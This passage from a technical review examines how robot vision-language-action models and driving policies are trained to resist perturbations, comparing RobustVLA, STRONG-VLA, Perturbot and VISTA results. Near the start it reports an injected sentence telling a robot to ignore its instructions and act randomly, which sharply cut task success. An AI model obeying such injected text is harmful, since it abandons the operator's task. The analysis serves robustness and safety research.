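Errors in the actions were also very harmful. A constant bias of 0.03 in every action value, about 1.5% of the range, reduced success to 23.0%, while random noise with a standard deviation ten times as large reduced it to 31.4%. This fits the lane-keeping example, in which errors of the same sign add up and errors of opposite sign cancel. Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of a VLA, but this ranking partly reflects their choice to compare changes as percentages of each input's or output's range. An error of 5% in every action moves the arm, whereas 5% noise in an image is hard to see.

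Unusual text can be even worse. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) added a sentence telling the robot to ignore its instructions and act randomly. Success fell from 96.5% to 1.75% for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, and from 89.75% to 68.75% for π0. A harmless description of the room, placed before the task, reduced π0's success to 2.25%. If the software cuts off long instructions, the network may never have received the task. A network that makes little use of an instruction's meaning can still fail when given text unlike any it trained on, so these results don't necessarily conflict with LIBERO-Plus.

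### RobustVLA by Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues fine-tune the VLA on the sum of three losses, with equal weights. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of demonstrations and compute the ordinary flow-matching loss, called the clean loss.
2. Use PGD to find the change δ to the demonstrated action that raises the loss most, with no value changing by more than 0.03. Compute the loss with A + δ as the target.
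3. Pick one kind of input change, such as a rotated image or a reworded instruction, and apply it. Add the most damaging pixel change that PGD finds within 8 colour steps. Compute the loss with the original action as the target.
4. Add the three losses and update the weights.

The paper calls this the TRADES objective, but TRADES compares the network's output on an original input with its output on the altered version. Here every loss compares the network's output with a target action, so the method is closer to training on a mixture of original and altered demonstrations.

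The worst-case action noise has a less obvious effect than its name suggests. In the numerical example, δ = 0.03 changes the correct velocity from 1 to 1.03. Let e be the error in the predicted velocity, and ignore the small effect of δ on the network's input. The search moves the target away from the prediction, so the loss becomes

(|e| + 0.03)² = e² + 0.06|e| + 0.0009

In this simplified version, the noise mainly penalizes small errors, because the new term 0.06|e| grows more slowly than e². The new term is six times as large as e² at an error of 0.01 but about an eighth as large at an error of 0.5. The noise should therefore make the network's actions more precise. Guo and colleagues instead interpret the added loss as a penalty on outliers, meaning demonstrations that the network fits badly.

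Training on recorded images can't teach a robot arm much about recovering from its mistakes, because the images don't change in response to its actions. If a wrong action would have moved the gripper 2 cm to the left, the training image still shows the view from the original position. DAgger, by contrast, collects examples from the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

The input change in the third step comes from a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. After n training steps, it picks the change with the highest value of

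r + √(log n / m)

where r is the average increase in loss that the change has caused, on a standardized scale, and m is the number of times the algorithm has picked it. For example, after 100 steps, a change with r = 0.5 that it has picked 40 times scores 0.84. One with r = 0.1 that it has picked only five times scores 1.06, so it goes next. The algorithm thus favours harmful changes but keeps checking the others. (The published pseudocode records the loss with a minus sign, which would favour the least harmful changes. This looks like a misprint, since the equations and text agree on the opposite.)

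"Harmful" here means raising the loss on recorded data. Guo and colleagues support this measure with a correlation of −0.95 between loss under worst-case action noise and task success under altered actions. The success rates they give at the two ends of the range match those from a comparison of four models, so the correlation may have been calculated from as few as four points.

### Random changes and selected changes

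The table gives percent success rates on LIBERO for some of the 17 changes. The version with random changes picks input changes at random and has no worst-case action noise.

| Change | π0 | Random changes | Full method without the bandit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Constant action bias | 23.0 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| External force on the arm | 37.1 | 31.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
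| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Gaussian image noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Restructured sentence | 84.7 | 72.3 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| Distracting instruction | 79.2 | 56.7 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

The full method outperformed π0 under every change, by 14.0 percentage points on average. Almost half of this gain came from the two kinds of pixel noise. Over the other 15 changes, the full method averaged 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for π0.

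Training on random changes made π0 worse under 11 of the 17 changes. This comparison overstates the importance of selection, because the random version also lacks the action noise. Removing only the bandit from the full method lowered performance by 7.3 points, which is a better estimate of the bandit's contribution. Removing the action noise lowered performance by 4.9 points, and removing the input changes lowered it by 11.8.

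With generated weather, random draws usually did about as well as a search for the hardest case. Selection may matter more here because the kinds of change differ so much. A model that trains equally on easy and hard kinds may spend much of its training on the easy ones. The bandit selects only the kind of change, not the worst rotation or wording, so its success isn't evidence for worst-case search in general.

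Some of the ablation results are hard to explain. Without the action noise, the success rate with restructured sentences was 82.3%, slightly below π0's, even though the model still trained on altered inputs. Guo and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

The tests also overlap with the training. Guo and colleagues don't list the changes used in training, and external force is the only tested change they name as new. Success under external force rose by only 3.7 points, so the 14-point average gain probably reflects mainly how well the model handles kinds of change it saw in training. The method also raised OpenVLA's average success from 34.4% to 47.6%, but they don't report a clean success rate for that model.

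### Tests on a real arm

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 for four tasks on a physical FR5 arm, such as lifting a bowl from a plate, with 25 demonstrations per task. Every method succeeded in all unaltered trials. They then added a neon light and irrelevant objects, disturbed the motor calibration and communication, and passed spoken instructions through speech recognition. They made the same camera changes in software as in simulation. They left out external forces, which could have damaged the robot.

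With these changes, the full method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. On the bowl task, Guo and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, with 40 altered trials for each method.

| Demonstrations | π0 | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

π0 improved with more demonstrations but was still far behind with four times as many. These differences are much too large to be due to chance if the trials were independent. They are also larger than the gains in simulation, perhaps because 25 training demonstrations contain so little variation.

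### The reinforcement-learning RobustVLA

Another method called *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) uses reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards mainly for completing the task. Because the arm acts under noise during training, it can reach the states that its errors lead to. Guo and colleagues' method can't provide those states.

The training loss adds two penalties to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning objective that limits how far each update can move the policy:

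L = L_PPO + 0.005 · R_Jac + 0.0005 · R_smooth

R_Jac is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the input, up to a cap. It discourages large reactions to small input changes. R_smooth is the squared difference between the average actions of the new and previous policies. It makes the training updates smoother but doesn't directly smooth the arm's movements.

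Computing the gradient for every pixel would take too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues compute it for the network's internal representation of the input. The penalty therefore doesn't limit how much a change to the image can alter that representation.

The justification given for the penalties is a bound on the reward lost to noise. The bound contains the factor Lᴴ, where L limits how much differences between states can grow in one step and H is the number of steps. With L = 1.05 and H = 300, this factor is over two million. The bound gives a reason to try the penalties, but it guarantees very little about a long task.

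The table gives average success rates on LIBERO. All three reinforcement-learning versions start from OpenVLA-OFT. During training, the last version also raises the noise when the arm succeeds often and lowers it when it fails often.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | Reinforcement learning only | With penalties | With penalties and adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image changes | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
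| Action noise | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotated image and action noise together | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The gains under single changes are small. In the combined test, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 8.7 of the 12.6 points gained, the penalties alone add half a point, and adaptive noise adds 3.4. The gain from adaptive noise comes entirely from one of the four groups of tasks, where success rose from 68.2% to 82.0%. The other three groups changed by between −3.8 and +2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation. They don't report success without noise, so it is unclear whether the method lowers success in ordinary conditions.

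### STRONG-VLA's two stages

Xie and colleagues argue that training on altered data conflicts with training on clean data, because altered images require a network to ignore details it needs for precise movements. They therefore train in two stages. The first lasts 50,000 steps and introduces altered instructions, then altered images, gradually increasing both the severity of the alterations and the share of altered examples. The second lasts 8,000 steps and uses only clean demonstrations, at a tenth of the learning rate.

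The table shows what each stage adds for OpenVLA.

| Training | Trained text changes | New text changes | Trained visual changes | New visual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Clean and altered data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

After the first stage, the model handled altered images slightly worse than the original model did. Training on clean data again fixed this and also improved the results with altered text. But mixing clean and altered data achieved most of the same gains, so including clean data seems to matter more than keeping it in a separate stage.

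The evidence for conflicting training signals is also weak. Xie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients on clean and altered data, which would be negative if the two conflicted. It was positive for every model and every kind of change, ranging from 0.08 to 0.66.

The model gained nothing on new visual changes, which Xie and colleagues see as a failure to generalize. These changes were the same kinds of noise as in training, except that they varied from frame to frame. However, the original model scored 68.6% under them and 70.25% without any changes, so there was little to gain. The result therefore doesn't show whether the training would help with visual changes that cause failures. The gain on new text changes is also uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about which of them were held out.

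How well a model resists a change also depends on how strong the change is. After both stages, OpenVLA succeeded in 65.0% of runs with moderate Gaussian image noise, but only 1.0% with the stronger noise that Guo and colleagues used. Guo's method reached 60.9% at that strength. On π0, STRONG-VLA did better than Guo's method with changed colours (93.3% against 69.5%) and worse with strong noise (81.3% against 93.8%). This comparison is less well controlled than Xie and colleagues suggest, because their figures for the other methods are identical to those Guo and colleagues published and were probably copied.

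Xie and colleagues ran ten trials per condition on a physical arm. Across five changed conditions, success rose from 13 to 21 of 50 trials when the arm placed a cube on a plate, and from 18 to 45 of 50 when it placed a carrot in a bowl. Without changes, success on the cube task fell from eight of ten trials to six, which could easily be chance.

### Perturbot and shortcuts

A VLA whose actions stay the same when its inputs are altered may be robust, or it may be ignoring something important. In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) try to teach a model which input differences matter. They observe that successful demonstrations contain misleading regularities. For example, the object nearest the wrist camera is usually the right one, and closing the gripper is nearly always followed by lifting. A model can imitate these demonstrations perfectly without checking the instruction or whether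 it has grasped anything.

Perturbot changes the training data in three ways and doesn't search for worst cases:

- An image-editing model adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's view, away from the gripper's path.
- Detailed captions state which object the arm moves, how and where.
- Extra recordings show random movements and failed attempts, with labels that describe what the arm actually did.

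Liu and colleagues tested this on π0.5, a successor to π0. A physical arm had to put a named object into a named container in 50 new arrangements. In separate trials, they measured how often the arm picked a distracting object and how often it lifted an empty gripper.

| Training | Task success | Picked the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
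| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Image noise, cropping and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| Added distractors only | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed captions only | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Extra recordings only | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |

Each change mainly reduced the failure it was designed for, and the three together raised task success from 42% to 84%. Generic image changes and more demonstrations did little. The rise to 84% is too large to be chance, but with 50 trials per row, differences of a few points between the other rows are not reliable.

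The last row shows why resistance to a distraction can be misleading. Without its wrist camera, the arm rarely picked the distractor, but it found the correct object in only 48% of trials. With Perturbot, it found the correct object in 90% of trials, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a score that needs no robot trials. R measures how much the model's action changes when it should stay the same, and S measures how much of a required change the model makes. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the score is

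2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A model that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with low failure rates in the shortcut tests. Task success in ordinary runs had a correlation of only 0.31, so it predicted these failures poorly.

The method also helped on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 two-armed tasks. With training only on clean scenes, its success rate in randomized scenes was 58.2%, compared with 46.0% for π0.5. The 46.0% matches a previously published figure, so some of the gain could come from differences in fine-tuning. In a better-controlled comparison, removing only the added distractors lowered success to 49.8%.

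These distractors were chosen at random, so random changes can work well in VLAs if they target a known weakness and keep the recorded action correct. When Liu and colleagues placed distractors anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, task success was 40%, slightly lower than with no distractors.

### Why ordinary success hardly fell

The table gives success without alterations before and after robust training, for the studies that report it in simulation.

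| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | π0 | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| STRONG-VLA | OpenVLA | 70.25% | 69.25% |
| STRONG-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 95.75% |
| STRONG-VLA | π0 | 89.75% | 92.5% |
| Perturbot, trained on clean scenes | π0.5 | 70.7% | 73.4% |

The differences are small enough that some may be noise. When Guo and colleagues changed only the bandit's settings, clean success varied between 93.8% and 96.2%, a much wider range than the half-point loss.

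Keeping clean data in training is the best-supported explanation. All the models in the table also trained on unaltered demonstrations, unlike the adversarially trained networks in VISTA. In the STRONG-VLA ablation, returning to clean data improved every measured result. The evidence is indirect, though, because that ablation has no success rates for clean scenes, and Guo and colleagues didn't test their method without the clean loss.

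Milder changes also seem to help. Guo and colleagues varied the limit on action noise, with these results:

| Limit on action noise | Clean success | Average success under five action changes |
|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 96.0% | 44.5% |
| 0.015 | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.03 | 95.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.06 | 93.9% | 53.2% |

Doubling the limit from 0.03 to 0.06 lost another 1.6 points with no further benefit. For images, though, the limit of 8 colour steps was as high as the largest limit in VISTA, where no network drove safely. Guo and colleagues don't report success under PGD attacks on the camera images, so their model may have avoided the usual loss of performance because it never became very robust to such attacks.

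Large pretrained models may have features that stay useful when small details change, but none of these studies isolates the effect of model size or pretraining. The partial success of the largest gesture classifier is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. LIBERO may also be too easy to reveal harm from robust training. If a model can score 95% while largely ignoring its instructions, it could get worse at using them without its score falling.

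### Harm that the success rates leave out

Guo and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues measured only task success. Liu and colleagues also counted wrong choices of object and lifts with an empty gripper. These errors are more closely related to safety, but counting them doesn't measure contact or damage. Zhang and colleagues' reward includes small penalties for fast or jerky movements, but not for collisions.

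Guo and colleagues describe harmful failures by ordinary models, which knocked over the bowl under action noise and sometimes drove the arm straight down towards the table when shadows changed the apparent depth. They say that their method was more reliable but don't count these failures for either model. The method probably prevented some of them, since an arm that grasps the bowl usually hasn't knocked it over first. Measuring harm during successful runs would require limits on force and movement like those in SafeVLA-Bench.

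Training for consistent actions could also create new dangers. Guo et al. and Xie et al. both train the model to carry on when an instruction contains distracting text. The model should ignore a meaningless suffix, but not added words such as "stop, my hand is in the way", and neither study tests whether the arm still obeys a real correction. Similarly, if an image is altered to show an object in the gripper's path but is still paired with the original action, the model learns to reach through the object. Liu et al. reject such images for this reason, and counting collisions would show whether that makes the arm safer.

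## Diverse data and pretrained visual features

Driving studies have tested pretraining on large image collections more directly than the VLA studies above, by giving similar small policies either raw camera images or features from a pretrained vision model. They have also tested whether recordings from more varied conditions help. These methods produced large gains in simulated driving without adversarial training. The main drawback is delay, because one of the vision models took more than two seconds per image.

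### How frozen features work

A vision model trained on a very large image collection has processed roads, trees and cars in many kinds of light and weather. Engineers can freeze this model, so that its weights no longer change, and train only a small policy network on its output. If g is the frozen model and h the policy network, standard training becomes

min over h of (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, h(g(xᵢ)))

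Suppose x is a daytime image and x′ shows the same road at night. If h changes its output by at most K per unit of change in the features, then

|h(g(x′)) − h(g(x))| ≤ K ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

The steering therefore stays nearly the same if the frozen model produces similar features for both images, even if the policy network never trained on a night image. This training doesn't guarantee a small K or similar features, so engineers have to measure the benefit.

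Steering also depends on where things are in the image, but models such as BLIP-2, which links images to text, normally summarize a whole image in a single vector. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) instead extracts a separate feature for each patch. For a given patch, the method adds a negative number r to the attention scores of distant patches before the model converts scores into weights. With r = −10, a distant patch gets about 1/22,000 the weight of a nearby one with the same original score. Repeating this for every patch preserves the layout of the scene but is slow.

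### Policies with and without pretrained features

The 2026 VISTA study by Mallak and Maalouf describes each driving condition by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. The main policies trained on 14 recorded drives, called traces, all from dry rural roads on summer days with cars. Each policy then drove 100 runs in each of 15 other conditions. The table gives average success, the time for one inference, and how far a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels in that time.

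| Policy | Success under shift | Time per inference | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms | 0.14 m |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms | 0.34 m |
| Transformer on DINO features (pretrained on images alone) | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 0.8 m |
| Transformer on CLIP features (pretrained on images and captions) | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 1.3 m |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 47 m |

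The convolutional network and the plain transformer both completed every run in the training condition, so testing only in that condition would not have shown a difference between them. The transformer's advantage under shift may not be general, because Wang and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch did about as well as convolutional networks in the same simulator. Pretrained features helped in both studies.

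Success with BLIP-2 features hardly depended on how many factors changed. It averaged 89.0% with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three, while the plain transformer fell from 63.3% to 56.3% and then 49.4%. The averages cover different sets of five, seven and three conditions, so the slight rise from two changes to three doesn't mean that an extra change makes driving easier.

These 15 conditions also leave out some of the hardest combinations. All the night tests and all the urban tests take place in summer, and no test combines rain with darkness. Elsewhere in the study, some combinations of season and night reduced success by over 80%, but those policies were trained in other conditions, such as spring. The 88.5% average therefore doesn't cover the kind of shift that reduced success the most.

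### Large gains at night and smaller gains in town

The policy also performed well below its average in one condition. With BLIP-2 features, it succeeded in only 60.6% of runs on urban roads in dry summer daylight, compared with 84.8% on urban roads at night, 92.1% on rural roads at night and 99.1% in snow. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes important edges easier to see. The day and night recordings may also come from different streets, which could explain the difference.

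*See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison. The scores below are the average share of a 20-second run that the car completed before it left its lane, came too close to an object or turned more than 30° from the lane's direction.

| Test condition | No pretrained features | Image-only features | BLIP-2 | BLIP-2, random half of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
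| Rural, autumn day | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Rural, summer night | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Rural, winter day with snow | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Urban, summer day | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Urban, summer day with rain | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Urban, summer night | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Pretrained features helped most when a rural road looked very different from the training images. They added little in autumn, when the ordinary policy already drove well, and BLIP-2 features added only 0.07 on urban roads by day. The urban gain was probably small partly because the policies had trained only on rural roads, and good features can't replace missing driving experience. But there must be another reason too, because image-only features did much better in the same condition.

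In the last column, the policy receives a random half of the patch features for each image, with zeros in place of the rest. The features largely repeat each other, with 17 of 64 principal components accounting for 90% of their variance, so half of them still carry most of the information. Random selection also keeps the policy from depending on any one patch. The average score rose from 84.2% to 90.4%. Eight of the nine versions that Mallak and colleagues tried scored higher than the full set of patches, and the ninth fell to 79.5%.

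Wang and colleagues also compared policies on a full-size Lexus, on a rural test track in summer, two years after the training recordings. They counted each intervention by the safety driver as a crash. While following the lane, the ordinary policy, which had no pretrained features, had 7.3 crashes per kilometre and the policy with BLIP-2 features had none. The paper gives no distance for this test, so the zero is hard to interpret. The obstacle results are clearer. With pedestrians, roadblocks, cones, chairs and a toy house in the way, the ordinary policy failed in 46 of 50 trials and the BLIP-2 policy in one. These trials included the real processing delay of the BLIP-2 policy, which handled only about three images per second, compared with 10 to 30 for ordinary policies. Pretrained features made this car safer despite its slower reactions, at least at the speeds used on the track.

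Success in simulation can also come from flaws in the simulator. Wang and colleagues replaced image features with features of words to see which concepts mattered, and found that "dark" was important for returning to the lane. When the car is far off course, VISTA has no recorded content for the edge of the image, so it displays black pixels there, and the policy had learned to use them.

### More recordings or more kinds of recording

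Extra recordings of the same condition helped only a little. The plain transformer averaged 52.4% under shift with 5 summer traces and 57.2% with 14. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from more data, but they compare 5 spring traces with 14 summer ones, and the choice of season accounts for more than half of that gain. A policy trained on a single autumn trace reached 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for 5 spring traces. Each policy was tested on conditions other than its own, so the test conditions differ somewhat and small differences between seasons mean little.

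They also recommend training in winter if only one factor is likely to change, because a winter policy succeeded in 98% of runs after one change. However, only one of the conditions listed for the summer policies differs from a snowy winter day by a single factor. It has the same kind of road, with animals instead of cars, so the 98% may reflect one easy change.

Adding recordings from new conditions gave larger gains, mostly where those recordings resembled the test. The table shows success for three versions of the BLIP-2 policy, with dashes for missing results.

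| Test condition | Trained on rural summer days | Rural summer nights added | Urban summer days also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer day | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Rural, winter day with snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Urban, summer day | 60.6% | 70.1% | – |
| Urban, summer day, animals | 63.6% | – | 87.5% |
| Urban, summer day with rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, summer night | 84.8% | 89.2% | – |

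Rural night recordings raised success on daytime urban roads from 60.6% to 70.1%. With 100 runs per condition, that gain is only about 1.4 standard errors if each run either succeeded or failed. Success on rainy urban roads fell slightly. The gains from urban recordings are more convincing, at 24 points with animals and 12 points in rain. Success in snow fell by 5 points, so broader training can slightly reduce success in some conditions. The table doesn't give the number of recordings behind each version, so we can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

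Variety can also come from the car's position. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts the simulated car off centre and pairs each re-rendered image with steering from a controller with access to the car's true position. This extends Pomerleau's shifted images and improved recovery from bad positions. Wang and colleagues create variety without new images. BLIP-2 represents images and words in the same space, so they can replace the features of a tree, for example, with those of the word "house". Scores rose by 5.5% on average, but fell by up to 5.1% on rural roads at night.

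Longer input histories made driving worse. With 16 consecutive frames as input, the transformer's average under shift fell from 57.2% to 49.2%, and it succeeded in only 61% of runs even in its training condition. Mallak and Maalouf describe such policies as more resilient to a first change, but a policy's success rate has less room to fall when it already fails in familiar conditions.

### Inference delay as a safety cost

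The BLIP-2 policy's success rate almost certainly does not include the effect of its 2.36-second delay, so it shows how well the policy would drive if computation were instantaneous. In the training procedure that Amini and colleagues describe for VISTA, the simulator moves forward only after the controller has returned a command, and Mallak and Maalouf mention no added delay in their test protocol. A run lasts 6.7 seconds, so with real delays the policy could have finished only two commands per run, and it would be surprising if a car could complete 88.5% of its runs that way.

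The lane-keeping example shows what delay can do even when perception is perfect. If each estimate of the offset is d steps old, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.2e(t−d)

With a delay of up to seven steps, the offset eventually shrinks to zero. With eight or more, the car swings farther and farther from side to side until it leaves the lane. If a step lasts 0.1 s, the limit is between 0.7 and 0.8 s.

A delay of 2.36 s is about 24 steps. To stay stable, the controller would have to remove less than 6.4% of the offset per step instead of 20%. The sideways push of 0.05 m per step would then hold the car at least 0.05/0.064 ≈ 0.78 m off centre, which leaves at most 7 cm to the edge of the lane. A better controller could use the car's known motion to estimate its current position, but no controller can react to a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the image.

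Delay causes a similar loss of control in closed-loop tests. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated cars completed over 91% of routes with up to 100 ms of added delay. At 200 ms they completed at most about 8%, and 83% to 100% of runs ended in collisions. *SWIFT* (2026) found a more gradual decline for another driving system in the CARLA simulator. The system's driving score was 75.6 at 100 ms, 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at one second, when fewer than 1% of routes succeeded. The system also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so these scores reflect both effects.

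Delay also matters on real roads. *DrivingBench* (2026) had general vision-language models drive a Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they computed. With the Astra model, the car had typically travelled about 4 m since the latest image when it accepted the next command. Inference time is only part of the delay, because the software also has to receive the image and send the result. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a driving model met a 1.2-second deadline when only inference time was counted, but missed it when these other delays were included.

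By these standards, DINO and CLIP features look fast enough for many cars, but BLIP-2 features do not. The success rate with CLIP features was only 2.1 points lower than with BLIP-2 features, and CLIP was about 35 times faster. Using half the patches cuts the slowest part of the BLIP-2 calculation from 2.17 s to 1.11 s, but a car at 20 m/s still travels 22 m in that time. Mallak and colleagues report a 2.4-fold speed-up, but their measured times give a factor of about 1.9. They apparently added together the percentage gains of separate components.

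Engineers can compensate for some of the delay. In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) trained policies for small model cars to output the steering command that would be needed when the computation finished. For recordings at 20 frames per second and a delay of 100 ms, this means pairing each image with the command from two frames later. The training made the cars much less sensitive to delay. Driving slowly also helps because the car travels less far before a command takes effect. However, policies trained on fast driving performed poorly at low speed, where the same image requires later steering, so testing at low speed for safety can itself introduce a distribution shift.

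Simulators can also include the delay. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) measures how long each inference takes and advances the simulation by that long. Repeating the VISTA comparison this way would very likely reverse the ranking of BLIP-2 and CLIP.

### Training procedures in the RoboSense challenge

The RoboSense 2025 challenge, which had 143 registered teams, tested robot perception under several other shifts. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that better training procedures often improved robustness more than minor changes to network architecture did. These procedures included training on corrupted images, broader pretraining and careful selection of automatically generated labels.

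Most of the evidence is open-loop. Four of the five tracks scored outputs on fixed data: answers to questions about corrupted driving images, objects detected by LiDAR sensors placed in new positions, aerial images matched to descriptions, and objects detected from a different type of robot.

The sensor-placement track only partly supports the conclusion. One team kept the baseline detector and raised its mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 0.605 to 0.729 by merging several consecutive LiDAR scans. Adding training data from different sensor positions then raised it only to 0.743, so most of the gain came from merging scans. The winning team reached 0.784 partly by changing how the network represents the shape of nearby points.

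Imitating the new platform during training helped more when detectors moved from cars to drones and four-legged robots. One team randomly tilted the car's LiDAR scans to imitate how those robots move, which raised a car-detection score by 14.5 points. Training on the detector's own confident outputs for unlabelled scans from the new robot added another 11.0 points. Another team rotated each scan to align it with the ground, which added 5.1 points.

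Only the social-navigation track was closed-loop. Simulated robots crossed indoor spaces with up to six moving people. One team covered random rectangles in the depth images during training to imitate blocked views, without changing the network's architecture. Its robot reached the goal in 65.2% of runs, compared with 54.0% for the baseline, and collided with a person in 32.6%, down from 39.2%. This is evidence that random image changes can reduce collisions, although the teams' training runs were not matched in length.

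The robots were still far from safe. The winner collided with a person in 32.4% of runs. The team with the lowest collision rate, 30.8%, finished outside the top five. The ranking formula used success, path length and distance from people, but not collisions.

### Comparisons at equal cost

In the VISTA study, pretrained features added 27 to 31 points to the plain transformer's success under shift, while going from 5 to 14 summer traces added about 5 points. This comparison is fair for someone who has only a few driving recordings and can download a vision model for free, but it leaves out the images and computation used to pretrain the model and the extra time per inference.

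Adversarial training is even harder to rank, because Mallak and Maalouf didn't include an adversarially trained policy. The earlier VISTA experiments by Lechner, Amini and colleagues counted crashes and used different recordings, network sizes and test conditions. Their training data included both summer and winter, while the main policies in the 2026 study trained only on summer days. Adversarial training requires extra computation before deployment but adds no delay on the road, whereas a large frozen model adds delay to every decision.

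The methods also address different risks. Pretrained features can keep a car on the road at night and still fail under a pixel attack, as the pretrained gesture classifiers did after standard training. To rank the methods for ordinary driving, researchers would need to give each one the same recordings, total training computation and limit on inference time, then count failures with the inference delay included. Adding pixel attacks to some of the runs would show whether adversarial training adds enough protection to be worth using.

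## What closed-loop tests can and cannot show about safety

A closed-loop test is a better guide to safety than accuracy on recorded images. However, its result applies to the whole robot, including its controller and safety rules, and only under the tested conditions. A few hundred successful runs also can't rule out a failure rate that would be far too high for a public road.

### When open-loop accuracy gives the wrong ranking

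*Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives open-loop and closed-loop results for several driving networks on Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Path error is the average distance between the network's planned path and the recorded one. The driving score, out of 100, is the same measure as in the earlier CARLA tests. Some of the networks were also trained to reproduce the internal features of an expert driving program, a method called feature distillation.

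| Network | Feature distillation | Path error (open loop) | Driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | no | 0.71 m | 50.06 |
| UniAD | no | 0.73 m | 45.81 |
| VAD | no | 0.91 m | 42.35 |
| AD-MLP | no | 3.64 m | 18.05 |
| ThinkTwice | yes | 0.95 m | 62.44 |
| DriveAdapter | yes | 1.01 m | 64.22 |
| TCP-traj | yes | 1.70 m | 59.90 |
| TCP | yes | 1.70 m | 40.70 |

VAD's path error is about half that of TCP-traj, but its driving score is 17.55 points lower. Across all eight networks, the rank correlation between low path error and high driving score is only about 0.29.

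Much of the disagreement between path error and driving score comes from the difference in supervision. The two measures rank the four networks without feature distillation in the same order. Path error was therefore a fair guide to driving score within that group, but a poor one when comparing networks with and without distillation. This is a problem for research on robust training, because standard and robust training also differ in what the network learns from.

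Path error can fail to reflect a large difference in driving performance, even between models with the same supervision. TCP outputs both a path and direct control commands, while TCP-traj drives by the path alone. Their path errors are identical, but their driving scores are 19 points apart. Driving by the control commands alone scores only 30.47, so mixing them in probably made TCP drive worse.

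In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues found that two networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Prediction error correlated better with driving quality when they chose validation data and error measures that suited driving. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues showed that AD-MLP, which uses the car's own recent motion and no camera, could match leading planners' path errors on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. In the results table for Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, AD-MLP has the lowest driving score and a success rate of zero.

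A low collision rate in an open-loop test is weak evidence that a planner is safe. On nuScenes, BridgeAD's planned paths led to a collision in 0.09% of cases with normal images and in only 1.83% with blank ones. The rate stays low even without visual input because recorded traffic is seldom dangerous.

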